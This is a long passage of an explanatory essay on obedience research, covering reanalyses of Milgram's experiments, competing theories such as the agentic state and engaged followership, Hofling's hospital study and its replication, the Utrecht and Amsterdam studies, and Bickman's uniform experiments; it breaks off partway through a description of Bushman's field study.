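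Each effect in the regression is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds. The coefficient for having no explicit command to increase the shocks is −2.79, which gives an odds ratio of 0.061. Multiplying the starting odds of 1.67 by 0.061 gives odds of about 0.10, or one person going to the end for every ten who do not. The expected rate of obedience falls from 62.5% to about 9%.

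The coefficient of −2.49 for two peers refusing gives an odds ratio of 0.083, which would lower the same starting rate to about 12%. The coefficient of +2.22 for the indirect role gives an odds ratio of 9.2, which would raise it to about 94%. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the indirect role's odds ratio runs from about 2.5 to 34, so it is fairly certain that the role increases obedience, but not by how much.

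The strongest effect, that of removing the command, is partly a matter of definition, because a subject told to choose any level he likes disobeys nobody by choosing 15 volts. Refusing peers, the indirect role, the friend and the disagreeing experimenters each appear in only one of the 21 conditions, so the regression cannot separate their effects from those of anything else peculiar to that condition, such as a less believable performance. It also cannot correct for the experimenter's departures from his script, and tape recordings show that he often went beyond the four standard prods.

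### Legitimacy and prestige

When an apparent volunteer took over the experimenter's role, 37.5% of participants obeyed, slightly less than the 44% in the other conditions. Yet the coefficient for this kind of illegitimate authority is +1.37, an odds ratio of 3.9, which would suggest that people were much more likely to obey someone with no standing.

Haslam and colleagues warn that the coefficient may reflect collinearity, meaning that features occurred together so often that the regression could not separate their effects. Only two conditions put a peer in charge, and in both the experimenter had also left the room. Starting from voice feedback, the model predicts that his absence lowers obedience to about 35%. In one of the two conditions, the researchers also coded the peer's orders as lacking an explicit command, which lowers the prediction to about 3%. The actual rates were higher,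 at 55% and 20% respectively, and the regression attributed the difference to the one remaining feature, the peer's lack of legitimacy.

The coding of the second condition is also disputable. Milgram's book describes a man who announced his own plan for raising the voltage one step at a time and insisted on it throughout. If his demands count as explicit orders, the expected rate is about 35% in both conditions, close to the actual combined rate of 37.5%. The apparent advantage of having no legitimacy then nearly disappears.

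Comparing the two conditions suggests that legitimacy did matter. Eleven of 20 people obeyed a peer whom the experimenter had put in charge of the shock levels before leaving, but only 4 of 20 obeyed the man who had appointed himself. The samples are small, but the difference fits the idea that an authority can lend its standing to someone else. When subjects refused to obey the self-appointed man, he tried to press the switches himself. Nearly all 16 who had refused protested, and five physically intervened. One lifted him out of his chair and threw him into a corner. Subjects were never this disrespectful to the experimenter, even when they disobeyed him.

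Prestige is separate from legitimacy, and Milgram tested its effect by moving the experiment away from Yale. Several subjects at Yale had said they would not have given the shocks elsewhere, so he rented a sparsely furnished office in a rather run-down building in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and ran the experiment under the invented name Research Associates of Bridgeport. Some subjects there doubted that the firm was legitimate, and one asked himself why he had not called the Better Business Bureau. Even so, 19 of 40 obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale.

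Milgram recognized that this difference was not statistically significant, and the setting had no reliable effect in the regression. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points more obedience in Bridgeport to about 37 points less, so prestige could still matter a good deal. The Bridgeport result looks ordinary beside the version at Yale with different actors, where 20 of 40 finished. Milgram suggested that people respond to the type of institution more than to its reputation, much as they deposit money in seedy-looking banks as well as elegant ones. He never tested an experimenter with no institution behind him.

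### Two relationships

Haslam and colleagues found that features on the experimenter's side, including his distance from the subject, predicted obedience about as well as features on the learner's side. This makes it hard to accept any account that considers only the experimenter's power. Doliński and Grzyb, two of the psychologists behind the Polish replication, take a similar view (Medical Xpress, 2024). They describe the subject as caught between two relationships and wanting to avoid both outcomes, because stopping means confronting the experimenter and continuing means hurting the learner.

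Milgram's variations made either obeying or refusing easier or harder to bear. Obedience was high when an experimenter in the room gave explicit orders, no other authority contradicted him, and the subject was some distance from the victim or someone else pressed the switch. It collapsed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, when a second experimenter said to stop, when two peers refused to continue, and when the victim in the next room was a friend.

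## Whether Milgram's subjects obeyed or had been convinced

A man who pressed Milgram's 450-volt switch may have thought it was wrong and done it because the experimenter was in charge. Or he may have thought that the research justified the learner's pain, or that a Yale scientist would never let a volunteer be seriously harmed. In the last two cases he was less like the clerk who pays an invoice she disagrees with, because he had been partly persuaded to continue. Psychologists have defended all three explanations and still disagree about how many subjects each one fits.

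### The agentic state

Milgram thought that people usually act autonomously and feel responsible for what they do. Inside a hierarchy, they can enter what he called the agentic state, in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's will and so not responsible for the act. Someone in this state may be horrified by what he is doing, but he does not treat the decision as his to make. If Milgram was right, the subjects had to be persuaded only that the experimenter was in charge.

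The procedure encouraged this attitude, because the experimenter told any subject who asked that the experimenter, not the subject, was responsible for any harm to the learner. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that Burger's replication used the same reply. Burger's subjects who voiced more concern for the learner needed more prods, but they were just as likely as the others to give the 150-volt shock.

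Other evidence fits Milgram's theory less well. Some of his subjects tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer, which would be odd if they saw themselves only as instruments. Milgram also asked subjects afterward to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, but fully obedient subjects blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the theory against this last finding. They argue that people had time to reflect and blame themselves after the session, and may have felt differently while using the shock generator.

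Researchers have since tried to measure how people feel while obeying. When someone presses a key voluntarily, the delay before the result seems shorter than after an involuntary movement. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, used this effect to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each key press, and subjects estimated the delay. Longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

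Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, summarizes her earlier work with real, mildly painful shocks. People had a weaker sense of agency when they gave shocks under orders than when they chose freely. They also felt less responsible and less guilty, and had less empathy for the victim. Of about 800 volunteers, only 27 disobeyed her. Three of those always did the opposite of what she said and three gave shocks she had told them not to give, so these six were not protecting anyone.

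Caspar's results fit the agentic state, but they don't show that a weaker sense of agency causes obedience. Tricoche and colleagues compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians and found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency even when they disobeyed an order to give a shock. The 27 refusals also come from an experiment that gave people much less reason to refuse than Milgram's did, because the shock was mild and the person receiving it was a consenting volunteer.

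Grzyb and Doliński tried to make subjects feel more responsible. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" never taught anyone and was really an examiner, with no reason to see the learner's mistakes as his own failure. They ran Burger's shortened procedure with 80 people. In one condition, the learner memorized eight pairs of syllables alone. In the other, the subject spent about eight minutes teaching him the pairs. The test and the shocks were then the same for everyone.

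Four of 40 examiners refused to press all ten switches, compared with nine of 40 teachers. The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high for the teachers, but the 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 9.32, so teaching may have had no effect. A Bayesian analysis in the same paper found the refusal data about seven times as likely if teaching had no effect as if it had one. But the experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

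Grzyb and Doliński think teaching made subjects feel responsible, but they did not ask subjects whether they felt that way. Working together may instead have led subjects to like the learner. They cite earlier studies in which chatting with the learner beforehand had no effect, and suggest a further test in which the pair solve a crossword together. For now, the experiment is weak evidence for the agentic state.

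Embarrassment could also keep people going without persuading them. Milgram noticed that subjects feared seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions in which an average of 55% of subjects finished when stopping meant confronting the experimenter directly, compared with 11% when it did not. A subject who continues only because he can't face an argument has accepted neither the experiment nor the experimenter's right to decide.

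### Engaged followership

In 2012 the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith proposed that subjects had followed the experimenter willingly. (The Haslam who pooled Milgram's conditions is a different psychologist.) According to Medical Xpress (2012), they thought the usual account failed to explain why and when people refused. In their view, subjects continued when they identified with the experimenter as a representative of science, and stopped when they identified more with the learner and the ordinary public he belonged to. They call this engaged followership.

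On this view, subjects had been partly persuaded, though mostly not by the experimenter. They arrived believing that science was worthwhile, and the laboratory and its equipment made the experiment look scientific. They could believe in science and still hate giving the shocks. In Kelman's terms, this was identification or internalization, not compliance.

To test this idea, the researchers had people judge how much each of Milgram's variations would lead a subject to identify with the experimenter or the learner. These ratings predicted obedience well across the variations. But Grzyb and Doliński point out that expert raters expected subjects to identify more with the learner in the version with spoken protests, yet 62.5% of those subjects obeyed to the end.

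Experiments that varied the cause people were asked to serve have had mixed results. Megan Birney and her colleagues tested the effect of a science's status in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022). PsyPost (2022) reported that people were more likely to follow instructions when they thought doing so would advance a "hard" science such as neuroscience rather than a social science. But Grzyb and Doliński cite a study in which people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the memory task as a purely commercial marketing test. Few people are likely to feel strongly about marketing research, so this result is hard to explain by devotion to a cause.

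Caspar's 2021 experiment offers evidence for both sides. To study disobedience, she needed more people to disobey, so she gave her orders through headphones from another room. She recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, and the members of each pair took turns giving and receiving shocks. Half the volunteers were told a scientific purpose for the study, and the rest were told none. Those who heard a purpose refused 20.4% of orders to give a shock, compared with 43.3% among those who heard none. But payment had a similar effect. Volunteers who earned five cents per shock refused 25.1% of orders, compared with 45.4% among those who earned nothing extra.

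Caspar found no link between refusing and identifying with the experimenter, and counts this as evidence against engaged followership. But its defenders hold that subjects follow the experimenter as a representative of science and may not care for him personally. Caspar's questionnaire included statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter," so it could have missed a commitment to science. Some people do seem to have this commitment. In pilot sessions for the brain-scanner research with Tricoche, nobody disobeyed, because subjects thought refusing would bias the study.

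### The fourth prod

The most obvious order in Milgram's script was "You have no other choice, you must go on." It hardly ever worked, though it should have worked well if subjects were following orders. None of Burger's subjects continued after hearing it. Gibson (2019) reports in *Obedience without orders* that of the 23 subjects who heard it in two of Milgram's own conditions, only two gave any further shocks, and one of them went on to 450 volts. One man told the experimenter, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

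However, only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth. Success rates could fall from one prod to the next even if all four were equally forceful, because the people still resisting would be more determined each time. The figures also leave out everyone who continued without any prod.

Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), dealt with this problem by giving each subject only one of the prods. They asked 100 people online to choose a negative word for each of 30 pictures of groups. The groups became steadily more pleasant, from the Ku Klux Klan in the first picture to a family out walking in the last. After each choice, the subject read the prod and clicked to continue or stop. The table compares the results with those from Burger's laboratory.

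| Prod | Continued after hearing it, Burger | Finished online | Average picture reached online |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 64% | 6 of 25 | 21.7 |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% | 16 of 25 | 26.9 |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% | 14 of 25 | 23.0 |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% | 11 of 25 | 19.5 |

In the online study, the appeal to the experiment worked best, as engaged followership predicts. But the data do not support Haslam, Reicher and Birney's broad conclusion that people do not naturally obey orders. More people finished after the order than after the polite request, although those who read the order stopped slightly earlier on average. The prods that independent raters saw as appeals to science were also the ones they saw as giving a reason, so the results do not show whether people responded to the appeal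 to science or would have accepted any reason. Subjects also had nobody to hurt and no experimenter beside them. Grzyb and Doliński call the task unrelated to Milgram's.

They also have two replies to the prod evidence as a whole. The first is that a subordinate may hear even a polite request from an authority as a command. When the finance director writes "please pay this today," the clerk does not think he is leaving it up to her. The second is that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that subjects could withdraw at any time, which gave them a reason to rebel. This explains Burger's result better than Milgram's, since Burger repeatedly told people they could leave, while Milgram's assurance was about keeping the money.

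Gibson agrees that direct orders worked badly, but thinks psychologists should stop defining obedience as following direct orders. His main example is a man in the shock-plate version. The experimenter asked him to push the learner's hand down, adding "please," and the man asked only whether to repeat the same question. He went to 450 volts without objecting, then asked whether to start again from the beginning. Gibson thinks people like him were responding to the whole arrangement of university, experimenter and assigned role, and that the experimenter needed the prods only when that arrangement failed.

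This convincingly answers the claim that Milgram did not study obedience, because people in offices and laboratories seldom wait for a formal command. But Gibson also found that the experimenter often improvised beyond the script, in ways closer to persuasion than to orders. Even the script let him assure subjects that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. A man who argued and then continued may have given in to the experimenter's authority or accepted his argument, and Milgram counted him as obedient either way.

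### Doubts about the shocks

Some subjects may have seen no moral conflict because they didn't think they were hurting anyone. Gina Perry, an Australian writer and psychologist, spent four years researching Milgram's archive and interviewing former subjects. She and her colleagues then examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared the shocks subjects gave with whether they said they had believed the shocks were real. Her team examined data from 656 questionnaires, according to spiked's *The Nazis were not ‘just following orders’* (2020).

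*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 18 of the 23 variations, subjects who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief were unrelated to the shocks, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in 190 times. The Stream quotes Perry as saying that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

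Subjects answered the questionnaire after the experiment, though, and someone who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to remember being suspicious. The comparison also groups people who had slight doubts with people who were sure it was a trick. Subjects who believed the shocks were real may have given lower shocks on average, but many still gave them.

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz were the first to analyze the interviews that followed the sessions in depth, according to The Psychologist. PsyPost (2019) reported that in recordings of 91 conversations, most of the obedient subjects justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed. Few gave explanations that sounded like engaged followership. Gibson objects that these subjects were defending what they had just done, so their explanations may not describe what they were thinking during the sessions.

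A subject could think that the shocks were real and still believe that the learner was not being harmed. He may have taken the experimenter for an expert and trusted his assurance that the shocks were painful but safe. He would then have been persuaded that they were not dangerous, but might still have disliked hurting the learner.

General disbelief does not easily explain what many of Milgram's subjects did. Some lied to the experimenter by telephone about the voltage, which they had little reason to do if they thought the shocks were fake. Elms remembered that he and Milgram were astonished by how emotionally involved most subjects became. Distress is imperfect evidence of belief, because people also show physical signs of stress when they shock a character they know is virtual. But in Grzyb and Doliński's experiment, none of the 80 subjects doubted the shocks, according to the debriefing,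 and 67 had pressed all ten switches.

Caspar avoided the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. Volunteers who experienced both conditions gave shocks about 32% of the time when they could choose freely and 68% under orders. Disbelief cannot explain that difference, but the shocks were much milder than the ones Milgram's subjects thought they were giving.

In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist of the University of Helsinki draws partly on Perry's findings to argue that Milgram constructed a bleak moral about human nature by refining the procedure until it produced high obedience, editing his film to emphasize the most dramatic sessions, and selecting what to report. Lönnqvist also says that interviewers pressed subjects until they explained their behavior as obedience. These criticisms don't establish why any particular subject continued. The man who gets the most time in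 Milgram's film repeatedly argues with the experimenter but still finishes, so viewers could see that obedient subjects resisted.

### How much people must believe

If Milgram's subjects were in an agentic state, they only had to believe that the experimenter was in charge, and could still think the study worthless and the shocks cruel. Such an authority doesn't have to justify its instructions, but it weakens when people are unsure who is in charge, as they were when two experimenters disagreed.

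Engaged followers have to believe in the authority's goal, so they would have done much less for an experimenter whose cause they disliked. People who continue because they trust that nobody will get hurt need to believe that the authority is competent and honest. They may not consider whether the cause would justify serious harm, because they don't expect any.

People in the same experiment can comply for different reasons. Caspar asked volunteers who said they had not deliberately disobeyed to explain why, and an independent judge sorted 70 answers, some into more than one category. Thirty-one mentioned helping the science, 31 mentioned respect for authority, and 17 said the shocks were bearable.

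Her data also suggest that people can obey without knowing what an instruction is for. Volunteers who heard no purpose still carried out about 57% of the orders to give another person a painful shock, compared with about 80% among those who heard one. Some were earning five cents a shock. All knew they were in a scientific study, so they probably assumed it had some purpose.

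## Nurses and office staff under orders

Milgram's subjects had no rulebook and knew little about electric shocks beyond what the experimenter told them. Nurses can judge a doctor's order against their training and written rules, but they may have to work with that doctor again. In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment testing whether nurses would follow an order that broke several of their rules at once.

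### An overdose ordered by telephone

In the study described in Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man telephoned nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and said he was Dr. Smith of the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr. Jones. He said he was in a great hurry and would sign the paperwork when he reached the ward in about ten minutes. Astroten was really a sugar pill, and an observer hidden on the ward stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

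The nurses had several reasons to refuse. Hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a telephoned instruction. Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the box. None of the nurses had ever met Dr. Smith, so they could not tell whether he was a doctor. He was one of the researchers, and his authority came only from the nurses' belief that he had it.

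Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug. Only one asked who Dr. Smith was and why he was on the ward. At another hospital, 12 graduate nurses and 21 student nurses read about the situation and wrote down what they would do. All the students and 10 of the 12 graduates said they would not give the drug.

The researchers interviewed the nurses within about half an hour of phoning them. About half of those who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

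Both groups of nurses differ somewhat from the clerk who pays an invoice she disagrees with. Those who missed the label did not know they were about to give an overdose. Those who read it inferred that the 20 mg dose was safe because Dr. Smith was a doctor, though he had never argued that it was and hardly anyone asked him to. This inference is close to what Simon meant by accepting authority.

The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. When people on a ward routinely break a rule, breaking it once more is unlikely to alarm anyone. Fear of an angry doctor is a separate motive, and obeying out of that fear would be what Kelman called compliance. Hofling's team gave every nurse the same call, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the result came from the doctor's title, the routine, the hurry, the fear or the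 lack of anyone to ask.

### The failed replication

In 1977 the researchers Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, and only two prepared to give it. This time the nurses knew both the drug and the physician whose name the caller used, and they were free to consult colleagues.

Both samples were small, but chance does not plausibly explain the difference in obedience rates. The 95% Wilson intervals are 78% to 99% for Hofling's study and 3% to 33% for Rank and Jacobson's.

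Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can talk normally with one another will not give an overdose merely because a physician orders it. That may be right, but they changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once, so their experiment cannot show which change mattered. Nurses who know Valium can recognize an excessive dose without a label, and they have less reason to assume the doctor knows something they don't. Nurses who can consult a colleague may find someone who agrees the order is wrong, and Milgram's subjects refused much more often when others refused beside them. Either the familiar drug or the access to colleagues could account for most of the drop in obedience.

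The effect of the physician's name is harder to guess. A familiar name should have made the order seem more legitimate, which would tend to raise obedience, but nurses may also find it easier to question a doctor they know. The two studies were also 11 years apart, and nurses' attitudes to doctors could have changed in that time.

To separate the effects of the three changes, a researcher would have to test every combination of them, which requires eight versions of the call (2 × 2 × 2). With 20 nurses in each version, the researcher would have to deceive 160 nurses. Simply Psychology doubts that a modern ethics committee would approve even the original experiment without strict conditions.

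In a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, as described by Simply Psychology, someone playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams practicing the resuscitation of a child, and 24 of the teams followed it. Every team member had colleagues in the room, which is indirect evidence that the presence of colleagues alone does not reliably prevent obedience, though a resuscitation leaves far less time for discussion than a routine dose of Valium. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged it poorly and when the senior physician behaved more hierarchically.

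In another simulation, 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watched a supposed senior anesthesiologist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight challenged him directly and 21 did not. The simulation tested whether students would speak up, not whether they would carry out a bad order themselves.

### Real orders that nurses doubted

For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking each to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a physician. These nurses had thought the order might harm the patient, so those who obeyed resemble the clerk more than most of Hofling's nurses did.

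The nurses who obeyed and those who refused differed in whom they held responsible for the potential harm, in a way that fitted Milgram's idea of the agentic state. They did not differ significantly in their backgrounds or in the circumstances they described. The difference in how they assigned responsibility is one of the few findings on the agentic state from outside a laboratory. But the nurses were answering from memory, and someone who has carried out a harmful order has an obvious reason to decide later that the doctor was responsible. Each nurse also chose which kind of incident to describe, so we cannot tell from the answers how often nurses obey such orders.

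Nurses in both groups mostly saw physicians' power as legitimate. Those who refused therefore rejected one order while still believing that doctors were entitled to give them orders, much as an employee in Barnard's account can find a single instruction unacceptable and still follow the rest.

Other nurses recall never considering the merits of an order. *Nurses and subordination* reports interviews with 15 former mental nurses, aged 63 to 98, who had helped give aversion therapy intended to change patients' sexuality. Most said their role was to carry out orders from doctors and senior nurses without question. One compared the therapy with the ward's rule about lining up the wheels of the beds, which nobody had explained to him either. "I didn't ask why – I just did it," he said. These recollections may be self-serving, since few people would now defend the treatment, but they describe an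 institution where doctors rarely had to persuade nurses of anything.

According to *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses now typically verify a doctor's order before carrying it out, often in pairs, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their standing if something goes wrong. On busy wards they sometimes skip the check and follow the usual routine. Dr. Smith created similar time pressure by claiming to be in a hurry.

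### Making a job applicant fail

Two Dutch psychologists ran experiments in Utrecht in which the harm was familiar and the subjects could see it happening. Critics can argue that Milgram's subjects doubted the shocks or trusted the scientist to keep the learner safe, but this is harder to argue about the Utrecht subjects.

Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986), in *Administrative Obedience*, told subjects that a man had come to the laboratory to take a test that would decide whether he got a job. As part of a research project, they ordered the subjects to make him nervous and disturb him during it. He failed the test and, as far as the subjects knew, stayed unemployed because of what they had done. More than 90% carried out the orders, a higher rate than in Milgram's comparable experiment.

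The subjects considered the orders unfair and did not enjoy the task. This is more direct evidence that people act without being persuaded than the sweating and trembling in Milgram's laboratory, which observers had to interpret. Subjects could still have been partly persuaded if they believed the research was worth treating the applicant unfairly, as the theory of engaged followership would suggest.

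The rate was probably high partly because hostile remarks are a milder form of aggression than electric shocks, and most people have more practice at making them. Meeus and Raaijmakers called this kind of harm "psychological-administrative violence" and thought it typical of modern life.

Obedience in Utrecht fell when the experimenter was absent and when two peers rebelled, as it had in Milgram's variations. Meeus and Raaijmakers describe the reductions as comparable to his. This makes it less likely that his results depended on the shock generator in particular.

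Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, later adapted the Utrecht procedure to encourage refusal. They ordered subjects to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another participant, one each time he failed a trial. They placed the subject near the victim and kept the authority at a distance, and 30% obeyed to the end. The comparison with Utrecht is loose because the experiments were more than 20 years apart and used different subjects, but the drop fits Milgram's variations, in which obedience also fell when the victim was closer or the authority was farther away.

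### A superior's reason not to hire Black applicants

Most of the orders described so far told people to do things they would not have chosen to do. An order can also free people to do something they were already inclined to do.

Brief, Dietz and colleagues (2000), in *Just doing business*, ran two experiments on hiring. Participants whose organizational superior gave them a business justification for discriminating against Black applicants discriminated more than those given no justification. In the second experiment, they also discriminated more than participants given a business justification by someone without legitimate authority.

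The researchers also measured participants' "modern racism," a form of prejudice that people tend to express through opinions, for instance that discrimination is no longer a problem, instead of through open hostility. When nobody had offered a justification, participants' racism did not predict whether they discriminated. When a legitimate superior had offered one, it did. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a simple way to write it is:

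discrimination = *a* + *b* × racism + *c* × justification + *d* × (racism × justification)

Here "justification" is 1 if a legitimate superior supplied one and 0 if not. When it is 0, the last two terms vanish and each extra point of racism changes discrimination by *b*, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When it is 1, each extra point changes discrimination by *b* + *d*, and *d* was positive. The justification therefore made the most difference to the more prejudiced participants. A company watching its recruiters' decisions before anyone gave the instruction could not have told which of them would act on it.

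A business justification is also an argument, so some participants may have been persuaded. In the second experiment, the justification had less effect when it came from someone with no standing to give it, which suggests that persuasion was not the full explanation. But participants could reasonably have assumed that a superior knew more about the business, which would have made the argument more convincing. Others may have already preferred white applicants and wanted only an excuse. They did not have to be convinced that the preference was right, only that the boss would bear the responsibility if they acted on it.

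### Predicting one's own behavior

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) gave 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam a chance to obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it. A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but he had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data.

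He now wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam, and he needed the student to write a statement persuading the friends he or she had named to take part. The statement had to be enthusiastic, use at least two adjectives from a list that included "exciting" and "superb," and mention no negative effects. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then for another seven at a computer in the next room. That room also had a mailbox and forms for reporting unethical research to a university committee.

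The researchers described this situation in detail to another 138 students and asked them what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

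More students did as they were told than the table shows. Nine of the 14 who reported the experimenter had written the statement first, so 123 of the 149 (83%) wrote it. Refusing should have been easier than in Milgram's laboratory. A student had to say no only once, could decide while the experimenter was out of the room, and had ten minutes to think about friends who might be harmed.

Students who obeyed gave reasons such as "It was expected of me, that's why I continued." Those who defied the experimenter talked more about their own principles and about feeling responsible for their friends. The researchers took this as a sign of Milgram's agentic state, although the students, like the nurses, explained themselves only afterward.

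Some students may have seen little to object to. One saw no harm in writing a message but would not leave out the risks. The committee had not yet approved the research, so a student could assume that it would stop anything dangerous. The experimenter also mentioned that students who cooperated might get paid work promoting other studies, which gave them a reason to comply besides the instruction.

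The three groups of students did not differ significantly on six broad personality traits, including honesty, or in how much they valued other people's interests when playing a simple game. The researchers acknowledged that, with only 35 students who refused or reported, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

A larger follow-up, *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), did find one. Researchers ran six versions of the study with 600 students in Palermo. Students were more likely to disobey if they scored low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures submission to established authorities, aggression toward people those authorities target, and attachment to convention. They were also more likely to disobey when two women working for the researchers rebelled in the same room. The women objected openly, and one offered to return her payment. This was much more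 forceful than the single quiet refusal that had made no difference in Burger's experiment.

In one of the Palermo conditions, before the usual request, a professor asked students to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him. He wanted this because she was very smart and might get in the way of his career. Only five of roughly 100 students agreed. A professor has some standing to ask for help with research but none to ask for false testimony in a private feud, and nearly all the students acted as if they knew this. The statement about sensory deprivation was also deceptive, but writing it looked like part of a study they had signed up for.

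The people who made predictions in Amsterdam and the nurses who answered Hofling's questionnaire badly underestimated obedience, as Milgram's psychiatrists had. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the Amsterdam and Hofling studies each compared one group's predictions with another group's behavior. Hofling's questionnaire group consisted mostly of students, worked at a different hospital and had nothing at stake. In Amsterdam, a description of the set-up may have made the option of reporting more obvious than it was to a student in a room with some forms and a mailbox. People also like to give answers that make them look good. A researcher could ask people for predictions and test the same people later, but the question might make them wary.

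These problems probably do not explain all of the gap between 4% and 77%. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange think people see themselves as better than average and do not account for how strongly a situation will affect them. Their students did expect more obedience from others than from themselves, but even their forecast for others was far too low.

Practical experience might make nurses more realistic about what they would do. The only two people in Hofling's questionnaire group who did not say they would refuse were both graduate nurses. But 12 of the 33 people were graduates, so chance alone would produce this result about one time in eight (12/33 × 11/32), and it is weak evidence at best.

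About 94% of Hofling's questionnaire group said they would refuse the order, which is close to what happened in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, where 89% of nurses refused. Perhaps people who read about Dr. Smith's call pictured an ordinary shift, with a drug they understood and a colleague down the corridor, and correctly predicted what they would do there. A hospital or company that asks its staff whether they would refuse an improper order may get honest answers that hold only under good conditions. It would learn more by finding out whether staff can recognize a bad order and have someone to ask about it.

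Telling people about the research may not correct their expectations either. In a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, which Simply Psychology summarizes, 414 adults read an account of Milgram's experiment and predicted how far they would go themselves. The researchers told half of them that 65% of the original subjects had obeyed to the end, but this did not significantly change their predictions.

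## Uniforms, titles and hoax police calls

The nurses who obeyed Dr. Smith knew him only by a title he gave over the telephone. People on the street often have only a stranger's clothes to judge by. Psychologists have dressed assistants as guards, executives or ordinary citizens and counted how many passers-by obeyed them. Leonard Bickman published the best-known of these experiments in 1974.

### A guard, a milkman and a civilian

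Bickman's assistants stopped 153 adults on the streets of New York while dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard. According to Save My Exams' *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, the civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, the milkman wore white and carried bottles, and the guard wore a police-style uniform with a badge but no gun.

An assistant gave each passer-by one of three instructions. Some were told to pick up a paper bag. If necessary, the assistant would explain that he had a bad back, according to Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*. Others were told to give a stranger a dime for a parking meter. People at a bus stop were told they couldn't stand there because it was against the law.

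Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, reported that people complied more with an experimenter dressed as a guard than with one dressed as a milkman or a civilian. When the instruction was to give someone a dime, Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* gives compliance rates of 89% for the guard and 33% for the civilian. If Bickman divided his subjects evenly among the nine combinations of costume and instruction, each group had only 17 people. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be about 67% to 97% for the guard and 16% to 57% for the civilian, which shows a clear advantage for the guard but leaves its size uncertain.

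The milkman also wore a uniform, but people did not obey him significantly more often than the man in a jacket and tie. They therefore seem to have responded to the kind of job the uniform suggested. Guards, unlike milkmen, give orders as part of their work, although neither has the authority to decide who pays for a stranger's parking.

Bickman ran a second experiment to find out whether people obeyed the guard because he was watching. The guard told people to give a stranger a dime, then either stayed or walked around the corner, according to *Dressing the Part*, an article in the uniform-trade magazine *Made to Measure*. People complied just as often when he left, whereas Milgram's subjects obeyed much less when the experimenter left the room. But Milgram's subjects had a much stronger reason to stop as soon as they could than people who were only giving up a dime.

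Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. But in two questionnaire studies, college students did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the other two men. Perhaps people cannot report what influences them, as when Milgram's subjects denied that the rebels had affected them. Legitimacy may also have been the wrong explanation.

### Role and status

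A uniform shows what job someone does, while an expensive suit suggests only that the wearer is successful. The psychologist Brad Bushman compared these two kinds of authority in field experiments published in 1984 and 1988. The student blog *Behaviour Change* (2014) describes the procedure with a female authority figure. She told a passer-by that a man was "overparked at the meter" and had no change, and ordered the passer-by to give him a nickel. Two observers discreetly recorded what happened.

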